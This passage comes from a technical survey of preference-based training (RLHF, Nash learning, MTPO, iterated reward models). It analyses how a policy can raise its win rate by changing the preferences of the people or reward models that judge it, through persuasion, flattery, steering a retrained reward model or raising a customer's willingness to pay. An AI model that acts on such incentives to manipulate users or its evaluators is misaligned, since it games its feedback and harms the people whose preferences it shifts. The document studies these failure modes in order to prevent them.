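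Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show the difference between a stable model and an optimal one. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The true probability is 1/2 + mX + εθX, so the predictions are partly self-fulfilling. The stable model has θ = m/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = m/(1 − 2ε). If m = ε = 0.2 and X = 1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 75%, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, but heads comes up only 77% of the time. Its squared error is still lower on average (0.183 against 0.188) because it has made the coin easier to predict. Similarly, a policy can raise its live win rate by making its judges easier to please.

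Retraining converges to a unique stable model if the data don't shift too much when the model changes, specifically if ε < γ/β. Here ε is now the most that the distribution can shift per unit of change in θ, γ measures how sharply the loss curves, and β limits how fast its gradient changes. If the loss also changes at a rate of at most L as the data change, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one.

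Preference games fail the curvature condition because a win rate under a fixed table is linear in the policy's probabilities. This makes γ zero, so the theorem does not guarantee that retraining converges, however weak the influence. Perdomo and colleagues prove that without strong curvature, retraining can fail to converge at any positive sensitivity. In their counterexample, retraining alternates between 1 and −1 although the stable point is 0. The two-response game behaves like this if people tire of persuasion, as participants tired of warm chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. With P_q(b ≻ a) = 0.7 − 0.6q, the only self-consistent policy is q = 1/3, but retraining alternates between always choosing a and always choosing b.

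A KL penalty adds the missing curvature. In the original example, where people warm to b, the regularised equilibrium for current users satisfies

log(q'/(1 − q')) = log(μ_b/(1 − μ_b)) + (0.6q − 0.2)/τ

where μ_b is the reference policy's share of b, q is the share now deployed and q' is the share deployed next. When τ is above 0.15, this update brings any two starting points closer together, so there is one self-consistent policy and retraining converges to it. At τ = 0.008, the setting in the summarisation experiment of Munos and colleagues, an evenly split reference policy leaves three.

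Retraining can have a unique outcome and still change what people prefer. At τ = 0.2 with an even reference policy, retraining ends with b in 80% of responses, whereas training once on people who had never used the model would give 27%. If the reference policy gives b only 10% of the time, retraining ends with b in 4.5% of responses. A strong penalty stops the outcome from depending on the starting point but makes it depend heavily on the reference policy.

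### Several models competing for the same people

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to several players whose choices jointly affect the data. Its examples include ride-share companies whose prices affect each other's demand, and mapping apps whose route advice changes the traffic they all try to forecast. In a performatively stable equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own choice, provided the data stay fixed at what the players' current choices produce. In a true Nash equilibrium, each player also accounts for how changing its own choice would change the data.

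The difference shows up when a player works out which way to adjust. The slope of its objective has two parts, one for doing better on the present data and one for changing the data. Stability sets only the first part to zero. For the live win rate against a fixed baseline, the slope is

(0.6q − 0.2) + 0.6q

The first part shows whether current users prefer b, and it is positive when q is above 1/3. The added 0.6q is the gain from making users like b more. With it, the full slope is positive when q is above 1/6. At q = 1/4, retraining would therefore return the model to the plain response, while a developer who followed the full slope would make the model more persuasive.

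In every preference game, a policy ties with its own copy in front of any judge. A small change in the judges' tastes therefore helps neither copy, and the second part of the slope is zero. So self-play by small steps doesn't directly reward influence when the two policies are identical, whereas training against a fixed baseline does. Self-play can still follow tastes that earlier deployment has changed, and a large change of policy can still be rewarded. For example, with shared judges, a policy that always gives b beats one that always gives a 60% of the time.

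Narang and colleagues combine the players' sensitivities into one number, ρ, which compares how strongly the data react with how strongly the fixed-data game pulls players towards its equilibrium. If ρ < 1, there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ. Their theorem guarantees a unique Nash equilibrium if ρ < 1/2 and a further condition holds on how the players' effects on the data interact. In the two-response game with shared judges and a KL penalty, ρ is 0.15/τ and the further condition holds, so the theorems guarantee a unique stable equilibrium when τ is above 0.15 and a unique Nash equilibrium when τ is above 0.3. These conditions are sufficient, and the 0.3 threshold is stricter than necessary for this game.

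Stable equilibria are also easier to find, since players need only the current data. To find a Nash equilibrium, a player must learn how its choices change the data. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, note that this relationship is usually unknown and that a wrong guess about it makes the equilibrium unreliable. They estimate sensitivity from how much the players' gradients change between rounds of retraining, then add enough curvature to the losses to make retraining converge. A developer could make the same measurement in a preference game and raise the KL penalty if successive groups of users gave very different gradients.

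This practical difficulty offers some protection, because a developer who only retrains on fresh comparisons isn't calculating how to change people. But a stable equilibrium may not serve everyone well, and Narang and colleagues call it an open question how the two kinds of equilibrium compare with the best outcome for the group as a whole.

### Why self-play guarantees don't cover judges who react

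Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, prove a typical self-play guarantee. After T rounds, the average policy's distance from equilibrium, measured by how much a rival could gain, is of order 1/√T. Proofs of this kind rest on regret, the difference between what a learner earned and what the best single choice would have earned over the same rounds.

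Ordinary regret, also called external regret, keeps each round's scores as they were. That is reasonable if the scores would have been the same whatever the learner did. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that it becomes inadequate when whoever sets the scores reacts to the learner. They propose policy regret, which compares the learner's earnings with what it would have earned by making the other choice all along, reactions included. (The literature calls the source of the scores an adversary, but it needn't be hostile. Here it is the users.)

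The two-response example shows how much external regret and policy regret can differ. Suppose users' tastes start at q = 0 and then depend on what the model gave them in the previous round. If the policy always gives a, it ties with the fixed baseline and earns 0.5 per round. On the recorded comparisons, b would have earned 0.3 per round, so external regret is zero. But if the policy had given b from the start, it would have earned 0.3 in the first round and 0.9 in every later one. Over 100 rounds, that makes 89.4 instead of 50, so policy regret is 39.4, and it grows by 0.4 with each further round.

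A learner can thus be guaranteed low external regret and still miss almost all the reward available from changing the judges. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes more generally that external regret has no natural interpretation once the adversary adapts. In self-play, the guarantee means that no fixed rival would have done much better on the comparisons people actually made, but it doesn't cover the comparisons they would have made after interacting with that rival.

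Arora and colleagues also show when a learner can keep policy regret low in bandit problems, where it sees only the score of the option it chose. If the adversary can remember everything, no algorithm can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For example, a judge might never forgive an early mistake, and the learner can't go back and undo it. Arora and colleagues give a general way to convert an ordinary low-regret algorithm into one with low policy regret when the adversary remembers only a limited number of rounds. The learner repeats the same choice for longer than the adversary's memory, so most of the feedback reflects the settled reaction to that choice.

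For a deployed model, this would mean keeping each version in use until people's tastes had adjusted, then judging it on the later comparisons. That would avoid misjudging a version by first impressions, but in the example it would teach the learner to choose b. Although policy regret correctly measures how much reward is available when judges react, a developer who wants to leave people's preferences alone shouldn't minimise it.

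### Tastes and training data that change together

The analysis so far takes P_π as given. Wei and colleagues specify how people change, which allows predictions over many rounds. In their model, users' picks become training data, and users' tastes follow the policy's output. Each response y has a feature vector φ(y) of length 1, which might encode its tone or topic. Users share a preference vector w, and their reward for a response is the dot product w·φ(y). When users see K responses drawn from the current policy, they pick y with probability proportional to exp(s·w·φ(y)), where s controls how strongly they favor responses with higher reward. When K = 2, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

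Let pₜ be the model's distribution over responses in round t, and p_ref a fixed distribution of reference data. If a fraction λ of the training data comes from users' picks, the two updates are

pₜ₊₁(y) = (1 − λ)·p_ref(y) + λ·pₜ(y)·Hₜ(y)

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − c)·wₜ + c·(average of φ(y) over responses drawn from pₜ₊₁)

Hₜ(y) is the factor by which users' selection multiplies the share of response y, and c is the speed at which users' tastes adapt. Wei and colleagues use different letters. When users choose between two candidates, Hₜ(y) is twice the probability that y beats a random response from the current model. The model update with λ = 1 therefore closely resembles self-play, although nobody designed the loop as a game.

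With no reference data, the model stops changing only when every response it still gives earns the same reward. This is true of the single-response end states described earlier, but also of some mixed states. For example, if two responses have unrelated features and users like both equally, an even split between them does not change. But if either response gains a small advantage, that advantage grows, as it does around q = 1/3 in the two-response game.

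Wei and colleagues prove lock-in only when the model already gives one response most of the time and users' preferences nearly match that response. Let g be the response's smallest reward advantage over any other when users' preferences match it exactly. The initial preference vector must lie within g/4 of the response's features, and the combined share of all other responses must be below g/8, or lower still if users are indecisive. If the responses' features are unrelated, g = 1, so the model must already give the response more than 87.5% of the time. The combined share of the other responses then shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. The theorem does not cover how a system reaches this starting point.

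### How much reference data is enough

The proof that enough reference data leads to a single end state requires

λ(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where L_p = 2e^(2s)(2 + e^(2s)) and L_w = 2s·e^(4s)

L_p bounds how much the selection step can amplify a difference between two models, and L_w does the same for a difference in users' tastes. Both are worst-case constants and are very large. Even for users who choose almost at random (s near 0), picks may make up at most a sixth of the training data. The maximum falls to about 0.3% at s = 1 and to about one part in ten billion at s = 5, the value in the main experiments.

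Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are conservative, and a small example shows how conservative they are. It has two responses with unrelated features, two candidates per choice and an evenly split reference set. Solving the equations directly at s = 5 gives a single end state whenever picks make up less than about 44% of the data. Above that, there are two end states, each favouring one response. A developer would need to know which side of such a threshold a real system was on, but the theorem is too loose to determine this.

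Wei and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image generator that initially produced ten kinds of picture in roughly equal numbers. Each round, it generated 10,000 images, simulated users selected 5,000, and the researchers trained the next version on the selected images, mixed with reference images in some runs. When users initially preferred aeroplanes and there were no reference images, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, the share of cats rose instead. When reference images made up 90% of the training data, the ten kinds stayed close to equal whichever one users preferred at first. The researchers also ran experiments with a second image model and with GPT-2, an early language model, on news articles.

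In the image experiments, lock-in and stability both occurred outside the conditions covered by the theorems. Lock-in began from a share of only 10%, far below what the proof requires, and the stable runs used a far larger λ than the proof allows. The experiments are weaker evidence about changing tastes, because the main ones set c to 0.01, so the preference vector still retained about 82% of its initial value after 20 rounds (0.99²⁰). In the aeroplane run, the model moved towards users who already wanted aeroplanes. In the runs with reference data, the images stayed similar, but the two populations' preferences must still have been far apart, so 20 rounds were too few to show them reaching a shared end state. Wei and colleagues report that varying c in an additional test mainly changed how fast preferences drifted, and lock-in still occurred.

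They also propose choosing the reference data to keep certain kinds of output from disappearing. The developer sets a minimum share for each kind and a cost per reference sample, and a linear program finds the cheapest mix that meets a worst-case version of the requirement. In one test, frogs, horses, ships and trucks each had to make up at least 8% of the output. All four fell short when the reference data was evenly mixed and made up half of the training set. With the designed mix, they stayed between 8.4% and 11.3%, and reference data made up a third of the training set. The designed mix cost about 7% more than the even mix that fell short, and a third less than an even mix large enough to meet the minimums.

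This protects the variety of the output, which matters if users' picks would otherwise eliminate a minority language or style, but it doesn't protect users' original tastes. Their tastes end up matching the output, so whoever chooses the reference data also influences what people come to like.

### What the co-evolution model leaves out

The most important assumption is that exposure always draws people towards the model's output. The setup leaves out fatigue, backlash and people learning to see through a persuasive style. It also leaves out outside influences, so people's tastes would never change in this setup if the model's output already matched them. Real preferences may also depend on the order in which people encounter things, or recover once people stop using a model.

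All users share one preference vector, which gives each response a single reward. The model therefore can't represent a majority cycle or two groups that want opposite things, the cases preference games were meant to handle. Beyond their main theorems, Wei and colleagues discuss extensions to separate groups, random individual changes and effects of exposure that level off. They also assume that the developer can observe the relevant features and users' preferences exactly, and they leave competition among several platforms to future work.

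Finally, the developer in this model only imitates what users picked. It never searches for a policy that would do better by changing users' preferences, so influence in the equations is a by-product of retraining. Optimising a live win rate against a fixed baseline would create an incentive to change those preferences further and faster than the equations predict.

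## Whether existing preference-game methods remove the incentive

Selecting policies by their live win rate rewards them for influencing people's preferences, because the people who judge a policy have been using it. Published preference games arrange the judging differently. Whether they remove the incentive depends on who makes the comparisons and when, what the policy can change before then, and whether the objective credits the policy for that change.

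| Method | Who compares, and when | What the policy can change first | Credit for the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot game on stored judgements | Raters, before training | Nothing about the raters | No |
| Self-play on whole trajectories | A judge, after each trajectory ends | Anything in the trajectory, including a person who takes part | Yes, if it affects the verdict |
| Multi-turn preference optimisation | A judge, after each conversation ends | The user's replies and state of mind | Yes, turn by turn |
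| Stackelberg learning | A judge who sees both responses | What the second player responds to | Only for the response |
| Multiplayer and risk-sensitive games | As in the one-shot game | As in the one-shot game | No |
| Iterative RLHF with foresight | A fixed oracle, between rounds | The learned reward model | Yes, for changing that model |

### Judgements collected before training

In single-turn Nash learning, the raters finish rating before the policy starts to train. Users' later preferences therefore don't affect the payoff, so there is no instrumental control incentive, but the broader kind of influence incentive can remain.

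Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer to a plain one when they first see the two. Without a KL penalty, the only equilibrium policy always gives the flattering answer. If months of flattery make plain answers seem cold, that policy changes its users' preferences.

A developer can also restore the credit after training by choosing among finished policies based on their live win rate. Choosing among ten policies is much weaker optimisation than training directly on the win rate, but it favours the same kind of policy.

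### Credit for a whole conversation

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy et al., 2024) extends self-play to trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions. Its algorithm samples several trajectories from the current policy, has a judge compare them, and rewards each one with the share of comparisons it wins. A trajectory that beats three of four others gets 0.75. Ordinary reinforcement learning then makes the actions in successful trajectories more likely. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) lists this algorithm among the methods that seek an equilibrium under a fixed preference model.

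Swamy and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated control tasks, where no person takes part in the trajectory. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) develops the theory for conversations, where a person does take part, and presents a method called multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO). At each turn, the policy receives the transcript so far, s, and writes a reply, y. The user then answers, with probabilities that depend on the transcript. After H turns, a preference model compares the finished conversation with another that began from the same prompt.

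Only the final comparison counts, so the algorithm needs a way to credit individual replies. It uses a Q-function, which gives the expected result of writing y at s and then carrying on with the current policy:

Q(s, y) = average of [P(final transcript ≻ π') − τ · (KL charges from this turn onwards)]

The opponent π' starts its own conversation from the beginning, not from s. A reply therefore earns credit if it leads to a conversation that beats other whole conversations, including ones that took a different course from the first turn. In self-play the opponent is a copy of the policy, and the update at each state is

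πₜ₊₁(y | s) ∝ μ(y | s)^(ητ) · πₜ(y | s)^(1−ητ) · exp(η · Q(s, y))

Lang and colleagues prove that the regularised game has exactly one equilibrium and that the latest policy converges to it at a rate of 1/t. This guarantee is weaker than Nash-MD's. For a ten-turn conversation, the bound on the policy's distance from the equilibrium is at least 40 times the single-turn bound after the same number of steps.

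The proof requires that the user's replies and the final comparison depend only on the transcripts. It still covers users whose minds change during a conversation, even though a transcript doesn't record what someone is thinking, provided that each user is new to the model. The policy chooses its replies from the transcript alone, so once the transcript is known, knowing which policy produced it adds nothing about the user's state of mind. Given that transcript, the probability of each next reply, averaged over the states of mind the user might be in, is therefore the same under every policy. The theory fails for returning users because the transcript doesn't record their earlier conversations.

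### When the judge had the conversation

Suppose two people each have a conversation with the model about the same request. The developer picks one of the two at random to read both transcripts and choose the better one. The chance that transcript u beats transcript v is then

½ · (share of people who had u that prefer u) + ½ · (share of people who had v that prefer u)

Swapping u and v gives one minus this number, so the comparison function is antisymmetric. It also stays fixed during training, because the change in each person happens within the transcripts being compared. Every MTPO theorem therefore applies, but the equilibrium can still reward influence.

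Suppose one conversation is neutral and ends with a plain recommendation, while the other builds up to a persuasive one, and the percentages are the same as in the earlier example of plain and persuasive responses. Of the people who had the neutral conversation, 30% prefer the persuasive transcript. Of those who had the persuasive conversation, 90% do. Averaged over the two groups, the persuasive conversation wins 60% of the time. If these are the only two options and there is no KL penalty, the equilibrium policy always chooses the persuasive conversation.

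The Q-function includes this result in the value it assigns to the first turn. Against an opponent that always has the neutral conversation, a persuasive opening has a value of 0.6 and a neutral opening 0.5, so training makes the persuasive opening more likely. Comparing single turns might have had the opposite effect, since raters who saw only the two openings could well have preferred the neutral one.

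Lang and colleagues give good reasons for judging whole conversations. A chatbot that asks for more details may look unhelpful until the user answers and the chatbot gives a better reply. They also mention a seller whose high opening price looks bad in isolation but helps raise the final price. In both cases an early move improves the outcome through its effect on the other person, and the Q-function credits both moves the same way.

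An outside judge who has had neither conversation, and whose tastes match those of people who have just had the neutral one, would choose the persuasive transcript only 30% of the time. With this judge, the policy can no longer gain by changing the preferences that decide the contest. But the transcript includes the user's replies, which the policy can still influence by changing the user's mind. If the persuasive conversation draws replies enthusiastic enough that the judge chooses it more than 50% of the time, influencing the user wins again.

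### The teacher and the car dealer

Both experiments by Lang and colleagues used an outside judge. In Education Dialogue, one language model taught a topic to another, which played a student with a preferred way of learning, such as lectures or discussion. Gemini Ultra, a Google model, compared pairs of transcripts. The researchers trained a smaller preference model on its choices before training the teacher.

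A version of MTPO that plays against a blend of the current and reference policies, as Nash-MD does, gave the best results. With Gemini Ultra as the judge, a 770-million-parameter teacher trained this way won 91% of comparisons with the model it started from and 71% with a teacher trained by multi-turn RLHF. With 3 billion parameters, it won 96% and 86%. With a smaller judge, Flan-T5 XL, standard MTPO won 72% of comparisons with Nash-MD trained on single turns. Gemini Ultra also produced the training labels, so its judgments mainly measure how well each method fitted that model's preferences, which Lang and colleagues acknowledge was the goal.

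The student never judged the teacher, so the teacher couldn't win by making its judge easier to please. It could still gain from what the student wrote, because the judge was told to consider active participation and whether the student felt comfortable asking questions, along with clear and enthusiastic teaching and the student's understanding of the topic. In one published transcript, the student asks for a discussion, the teacher agrees, and the student ends by thanking the teacher. Here the teacher adapted to the student's preference, presumably as intended. But a teacher that talked the student into liking lectures might produce a transcript in which the student seems just as happy. The experiment didn't measure whether students' preferences about learning changed, so it can't show whether the training encouraged the teacher to adapt to those preferences or to change them.

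In Car Dealer, a model sold cars to a simulated customer, and the preferred conversation was usually the one with the higher sale price. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the price reached an average reward of 58.4, and MTPO reached 57.1. When the methods learned from stored preference data instead, RLHF reached 53.2 and MTPO reached 58.6. MTPO thus scored about as well on price as direct optimisation did, although it was trained only on comparisons.

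Judging a car sale by its price leaves no human judge to flatter, but it doesn't protect the customer. The dealer earns more if the customer accepts a higher price, and can bring that about by making the customer want the car more. An outside measure removes the incentive to change people only if its result doesn't depend on those changes.

### A second player who moves later

In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, a leader policy generates a response y, and a follower policy, given y, generates a response y' meant to be preferred to it. The leader is trained to produce the response that does best against the follower's reply. A KL penalty keeps each policy close to its own reference policy.

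Suppose 40% of people rank three responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. Without the penalties, the leader always writes A and the follower replies with C, so 40% of people prefer the leader's response. If the leader wrote B or C, the follower's best reply would leave it with only 35% or 25%. The one-shot equilibrium instead gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which guarantees 50% on average. The leader's guarantee is lower, but it doesn't need to randomise.

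The follower is also useful after training, because a user who rejects the first answer can ask for another. If the three groups are equally large, three random draws from the one-shot equilibrium include a given user's favourite about 70% of the time. One answer from the leader and two from the follower always include it, because each of the follower's answers moves one step around the cycle.

The experiments support this use. One compared versions of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a preference model trained on 11,826 human-annotated dialogues. The leader tied with Nash-MD-PG (50.3%), while the follower beat Nash-MD-PG 59% of the time and the leader's answers 60.5%. In a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated benchmark of chat answers, from 9% to 35% for the leader and 45% for the follower. But the follower's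 accuracy on a test of following checkable instructions fell from 67% to 62%.

The comparison function is the same whichever response came first, and the follower's advantage comes only from having read the leader's response. Real users, though, read the first answer before they see the second. If a developer trained on judgements made in that order, a leader could gain by adding a line that makes any alternative look untrustworthy. The resulting game would still have an equilibrium, because the existence proof by Formenti and colleagues allows any payoff that depends only on the prompt and the two responses. But as in the conversations above, the objective would reward influencing the user.

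### More opponents, or a different average

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the single opponent with a population of opponents. If a policy's payoff is its average win rate, playing the population is the same as playing one opponent that picks a member at random for each response. The comparison function doesn't change, and with stored judgements the policy still isn't rewarded for changing anyone's preferences.

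The number of players would matter if the judges had used all the policies. In the two-response example, suppose the judges' tastes depend on the average share of persuasive responses across n policies. If every other policy always gives plain responses, a policy that always gives persuasive ones wins with probability 0.3 + 0.6/n, which is 60% with two policies and 45% with four. With enough competitors, it becomes an equilibrium for every policy to give plain responses, because no single policy can change the judges much. It also remains an equilibrium for every policy to be persuasive, so adding competitors at that point wouldn't restore people's original tastes.

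Risk-sensitive games change how the payoff is averaged. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* argues that an average can hide serious failures, and its motivating examples include models that learn to manipulate the small fraction of users who are most vulnerable. Suppose one response beats every opposing response 60% of the time, while another beats half of them 95% of the time and the other half 25% of the time. Both have an average win rate of 60%, but a player that considers only the worse half of its results would choose the first.

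Under such a measure, cautious valuations of the two players' payoffs no longer add up to a constant. The paper shows that the calculation self-play needs still has the constant-sum structure, provided that adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to the valuation. One policy playing against itself can therefore still find the equilibrium. The paper reports better safety scores with no statistically significant loss in win rate. Its proofs use a fixed preference table.

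Most of that analysis concerns risk over the opponent's responses, but the framework also allows risk over groups of people, which bears more directly on vulnerable users. Including this second kind of risk could weaken or strengthen the incentive. Suppose a policy can get a tenth of its users to prefer its answers to a rival's 90% of the time, while everyone else is evenly split.

| Starting preference of the users open to influence | Overall average, before → after | Worst-off tenth, before → after |
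|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48% → 54% | 30% → 50% |
| 50% | 50% → 54% | 50% → 50% |

If these users start out dissatisfied, a player that optimises only for the worst-off tenth gains more from influencing them than a player that maximises the average. If they start out like everyone else, it gains nothing from influencing them. It loses nothing in either case, because people who have come to like a harmful answer report that they like it, so they don't appear in the worst-off tenth that the risk measure was meant to protect.

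### When the learned model responds

In some other work the judge responds to the policy, but that judge is a trained model, and the preferences it estimates stay the same. No published preference game appears to make the human comparison itself depend on the policy.

The simplest responsive judge is a reward model that the developer keeps retraining. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of this with small language models. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, a larger "gold" reward model stood in for human raters, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. Over-optimisation, in which a policy scores well on the learned reward but badly on the gold one, declined from round to round, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds. The most reliable method kept the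 comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from the original model each time. Policies that were instead trained further from the previous round had trouble recovering once they had over-optimised.

Keeping all the old data works well here because the gold model's preferences never change. If people's preferences had changed between rounds, the same method would have averaged their old and new preferences.

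Wolf and colleagues mention performative prediction only as related work, but its framework helps separate two kinds of feedback. The data D(θ) that a model produces consist of pairs of responses and people's verdicts on them. In this experiment, the policy changes which pairs appear, but the verdict on any given pair stays the same. The problem with this kind of feedback comes from limited models and limited data. If the policy also changes the people, their verdicts change too, and better models or more data won't help.

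Retraining can also go wrong while human preferences stay fixed. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) treat the policy as a leader and the reward model as a follower that refits itself to whatever the policy writes. If J is the policy's objective, θ its parameters and φ*(θ) the parameters of the retrained reward model, the full effect of a small change in the policy is

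dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

The first term is the gain under the current reward model, and standard training follows only this term. The second, the steering term, is the gain from changing what the reward model will learn. Gauthier and colleagues show that including the steering term amounts to adding a correction to each response's reward. The correction is large when training on that response would move the reward model towards giving the policy higher scores overall.

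They argue that leaving out the steering term causes "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits an error in the reward model and retraining on the resulting responses reinforces the error. Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, puts an approximation of the term back:

correction = −(r(x, y) − U(x, y)) · ‖∇r(x, y)‖²

Here U is the true human utility, and ‖∇r‖² measures how much a training step on this response would change its own score. The correction lowers the reward of responses the model overrates and raises the reward of those it underrates. Since nobody can observe U directly, a second version, called lookahead, uses the change in a response's score between two successive reward models. If retraining lowered the score, the earlier model presumably overrated the response.

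The researchers tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, with another copy of the model in place of human raters. A Qwen model then judged the answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with access to true preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
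| Lookahead correction, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first version could consult the simulated rater while choosing which responses to train on, and standard training couldn't, so part of its lead may come from better information rather than foresight. The lookahead version is the fairer test. Its advantage is small (p = 0.029), and its win rate falls to 52.5% if ties count as half a win. In a separate simulation, standard training approached the best response and then drifted away, while the corrected policy stayed there. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true utility, consistent with the earlier point about limited models.

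Foresight can cause harm even when the policy is influencing a learned model. The approximation includes only how training on a response changes that response's own score, so it always penalises overrated responses. The full steering term also includes effects on other responses. A policy that followed it exactly could gain by writing good answers in a style that the reward model would then learn to overrate in bad ones. Gauthier and colleagues analyse a simple linear case in which standard training ends in a worse equilibrium, but their analysis doesn't rule out such behaviour in larger models.

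The game in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* is designed to find errors before a policy can exploit them. Formenti and colleagues train five preference models on different sets of prompts, then freeze them. A leader writes responses meant to make the five agree, and a follower tries to write an alternative that makes them disagree. Disagreement is a useful warning of error, since the models' averaged verdict matched a synthetic oracle in 92% of the pairs with the least disagreement but only 59% of those with the most. Training the two players raised the share of pairs that were both misjudged and above a set disagreement threshold from 4.4% to 9.6%. The untrained players produced more misjudged pairs overall (34%, against 19%), so the gain is in finding errors that disagreement can flag.

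A developer could send these pairs to human raters and retrain the preference models, which Formenti and colleagues leave to future work. This would correct the models' mistakes about what people prefer. But if users have come to prefer flattery, five accurate models will all predict that preference, and the follower will not reveal any error in them.

### Steering a model and changing a person

Correcting a reward model's errors brings it closer to a fixed target. But when the policy has changed the people who provide the comparisons, the target changes too, and the same kind of foresight can do harm.

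Suppose the retrained reward model always predicts its current users' choices perfectly. The steering term then contains only the gain from making people like the policy's responses more. This gain was also the difference between the full slope and ordinary retraining in the two-response example. A policy that followed the exact term would therefore have an incentive to influence its users. The approximation that uses the true utility is better here, because r equals U when the model is accurate and the correction is zero.

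The lookahead version has a subtler problem. Say 30% of people prefer the persuasive response b to the plain response a. The developer deploys a model that gives b 30% of the time, and the share of users who prefer it rises to 48%. If a separate Bradley-Terry reward model fits each round exactly, b's score relative to a's rises by about 0.77 between the two. Both reward models are accurate, but the lookahead correction gives b a bonus, as if the first had underrated it. If the bonus makes b more common, more people come to prefer it, and its score rises again at the next retraining. To avoid this, the developer would have to know how much of the rise came from a better estimate of people's preferences and how much from a change in the preferences themselves, and can't work that out from two successive reward models.

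## Choosing whose comparisons count

If a model has helped to produce its users' current preferences, a developer who knew those preferences perfectly would still have to decide whose comparisons the model should win. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a DR-MDP. Three use the person's rewards in real time, at the end, or one step ahead, so the judge is someone the model has had a chance to change. The other five are attempts to choose a different judge. The right-hand column below restates the objectives for preference games, which the original paper doesn't do.

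| Whose view counts | DR-MDP objective | Judge in a preference game |
|---|---|---|
| The initial self | Σₜ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | People's comparisons at the start, held fixed |
| The self without the model ("natural shifts") | Σₜ Σ_θ Pr(θₜ = θ under π₀) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | At each time t, the comparisons people would have made without the model |
| The current self, with no influence allowed | Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), but only for policies that leave the evolution of θ as it is under π₀ | Current users, but only policies that don't change their comparisons may play |
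| A privileged self, θ* | Σₜ R_θ*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | One chosen comparison function, such as that of fully informed people |
| Every reachable self | No total: every R_θ must score the policy at least as high as inaction, π₀ | Under every comparison function people could come to have, the policy must at least tie with inaction |

The earlier two-response example shows how these judges differ. Among people who have seen only the plain response a, 30% prefer the persuasive response b, compared with 90% of those who have seen only b. We assume that plain responses leave tastes as they would have been without the model, so always giving a counts as inaction.

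### People as they were at the start

A developer can keep the comparison function fixed by collecting comparisons only once, before release. At that point only 30% of people prefer b, so the equilibrium policy always gives a. Later changes in people's preferences can't affect the result, and every theorem about fixed comparison functions applies.

But freezing preserves whatever tastes people had when the developer asked. If an older model had already given b half the time, 60% of users would prefer it, and the frozen judge would choose b. The new policy would then raise that share to 90%. Similarly, if Bob started out as a conspiracy theorist, the initial-self objective would keep him one.

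This is lock-in, and it can also prevent harmless changes. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a robot works with a person who enjoys only delivering finished soups. Putting one onion in a pot would make the person enjoy that job too. A robot that maximised the person's initial preference would do best to block them from the onions, even where using one would have raised their score in the game. Asking people again from time to time may not help, because they may repeat the preferences that the system has kept from changing.

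A frozen judge can still reward an AI for influencing people. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and rates it −10 at every step. The best policy by his initial rewards is still to push him into poetry and keep him there.

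The same can happen with comparisons. Suppose 70% of aspiring poets prefer a reply that encourages them over one that suggests another career, but only 20% do after a year of writing. The encouraging reply wins under the frozen judge, and the winning policy changes what people prefer. This change is a side effect, since the policy would score just as well if their preferences stayed the same, but it still counts as an influence incentive by the broader definition.

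A defender could answer that Derek asked for this and that a good friend might encourage him too. Parfit discussed a "present-aim theory", under which a person's present goals should guide action, with no special weight given to future ones. Carroll and colleagues consider it broadly equivalent to the initial-self objective. They object that a system shouldn't keep someone constantly unhappy to serve a goal he no longer has. The assistant could avoid the worst of this by letting Derek change his mind, but then his later preferences would also count.

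### How much an old judge can hold people back

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, estimate the cost of anchoring people to their past with a mathematical model. Each person has values V, and a personal assistant holds an estimate M of those values. Social conditions favour certain values E, which change over time. For one person and one assistant, the equations are

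rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

Here w is how fast the person adapts to conditions, λ is how fast the assistant updates its estimate, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards that estimate. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero call α "alignment strength", which they acknowledge isn't standard usage, but it works more like influence.

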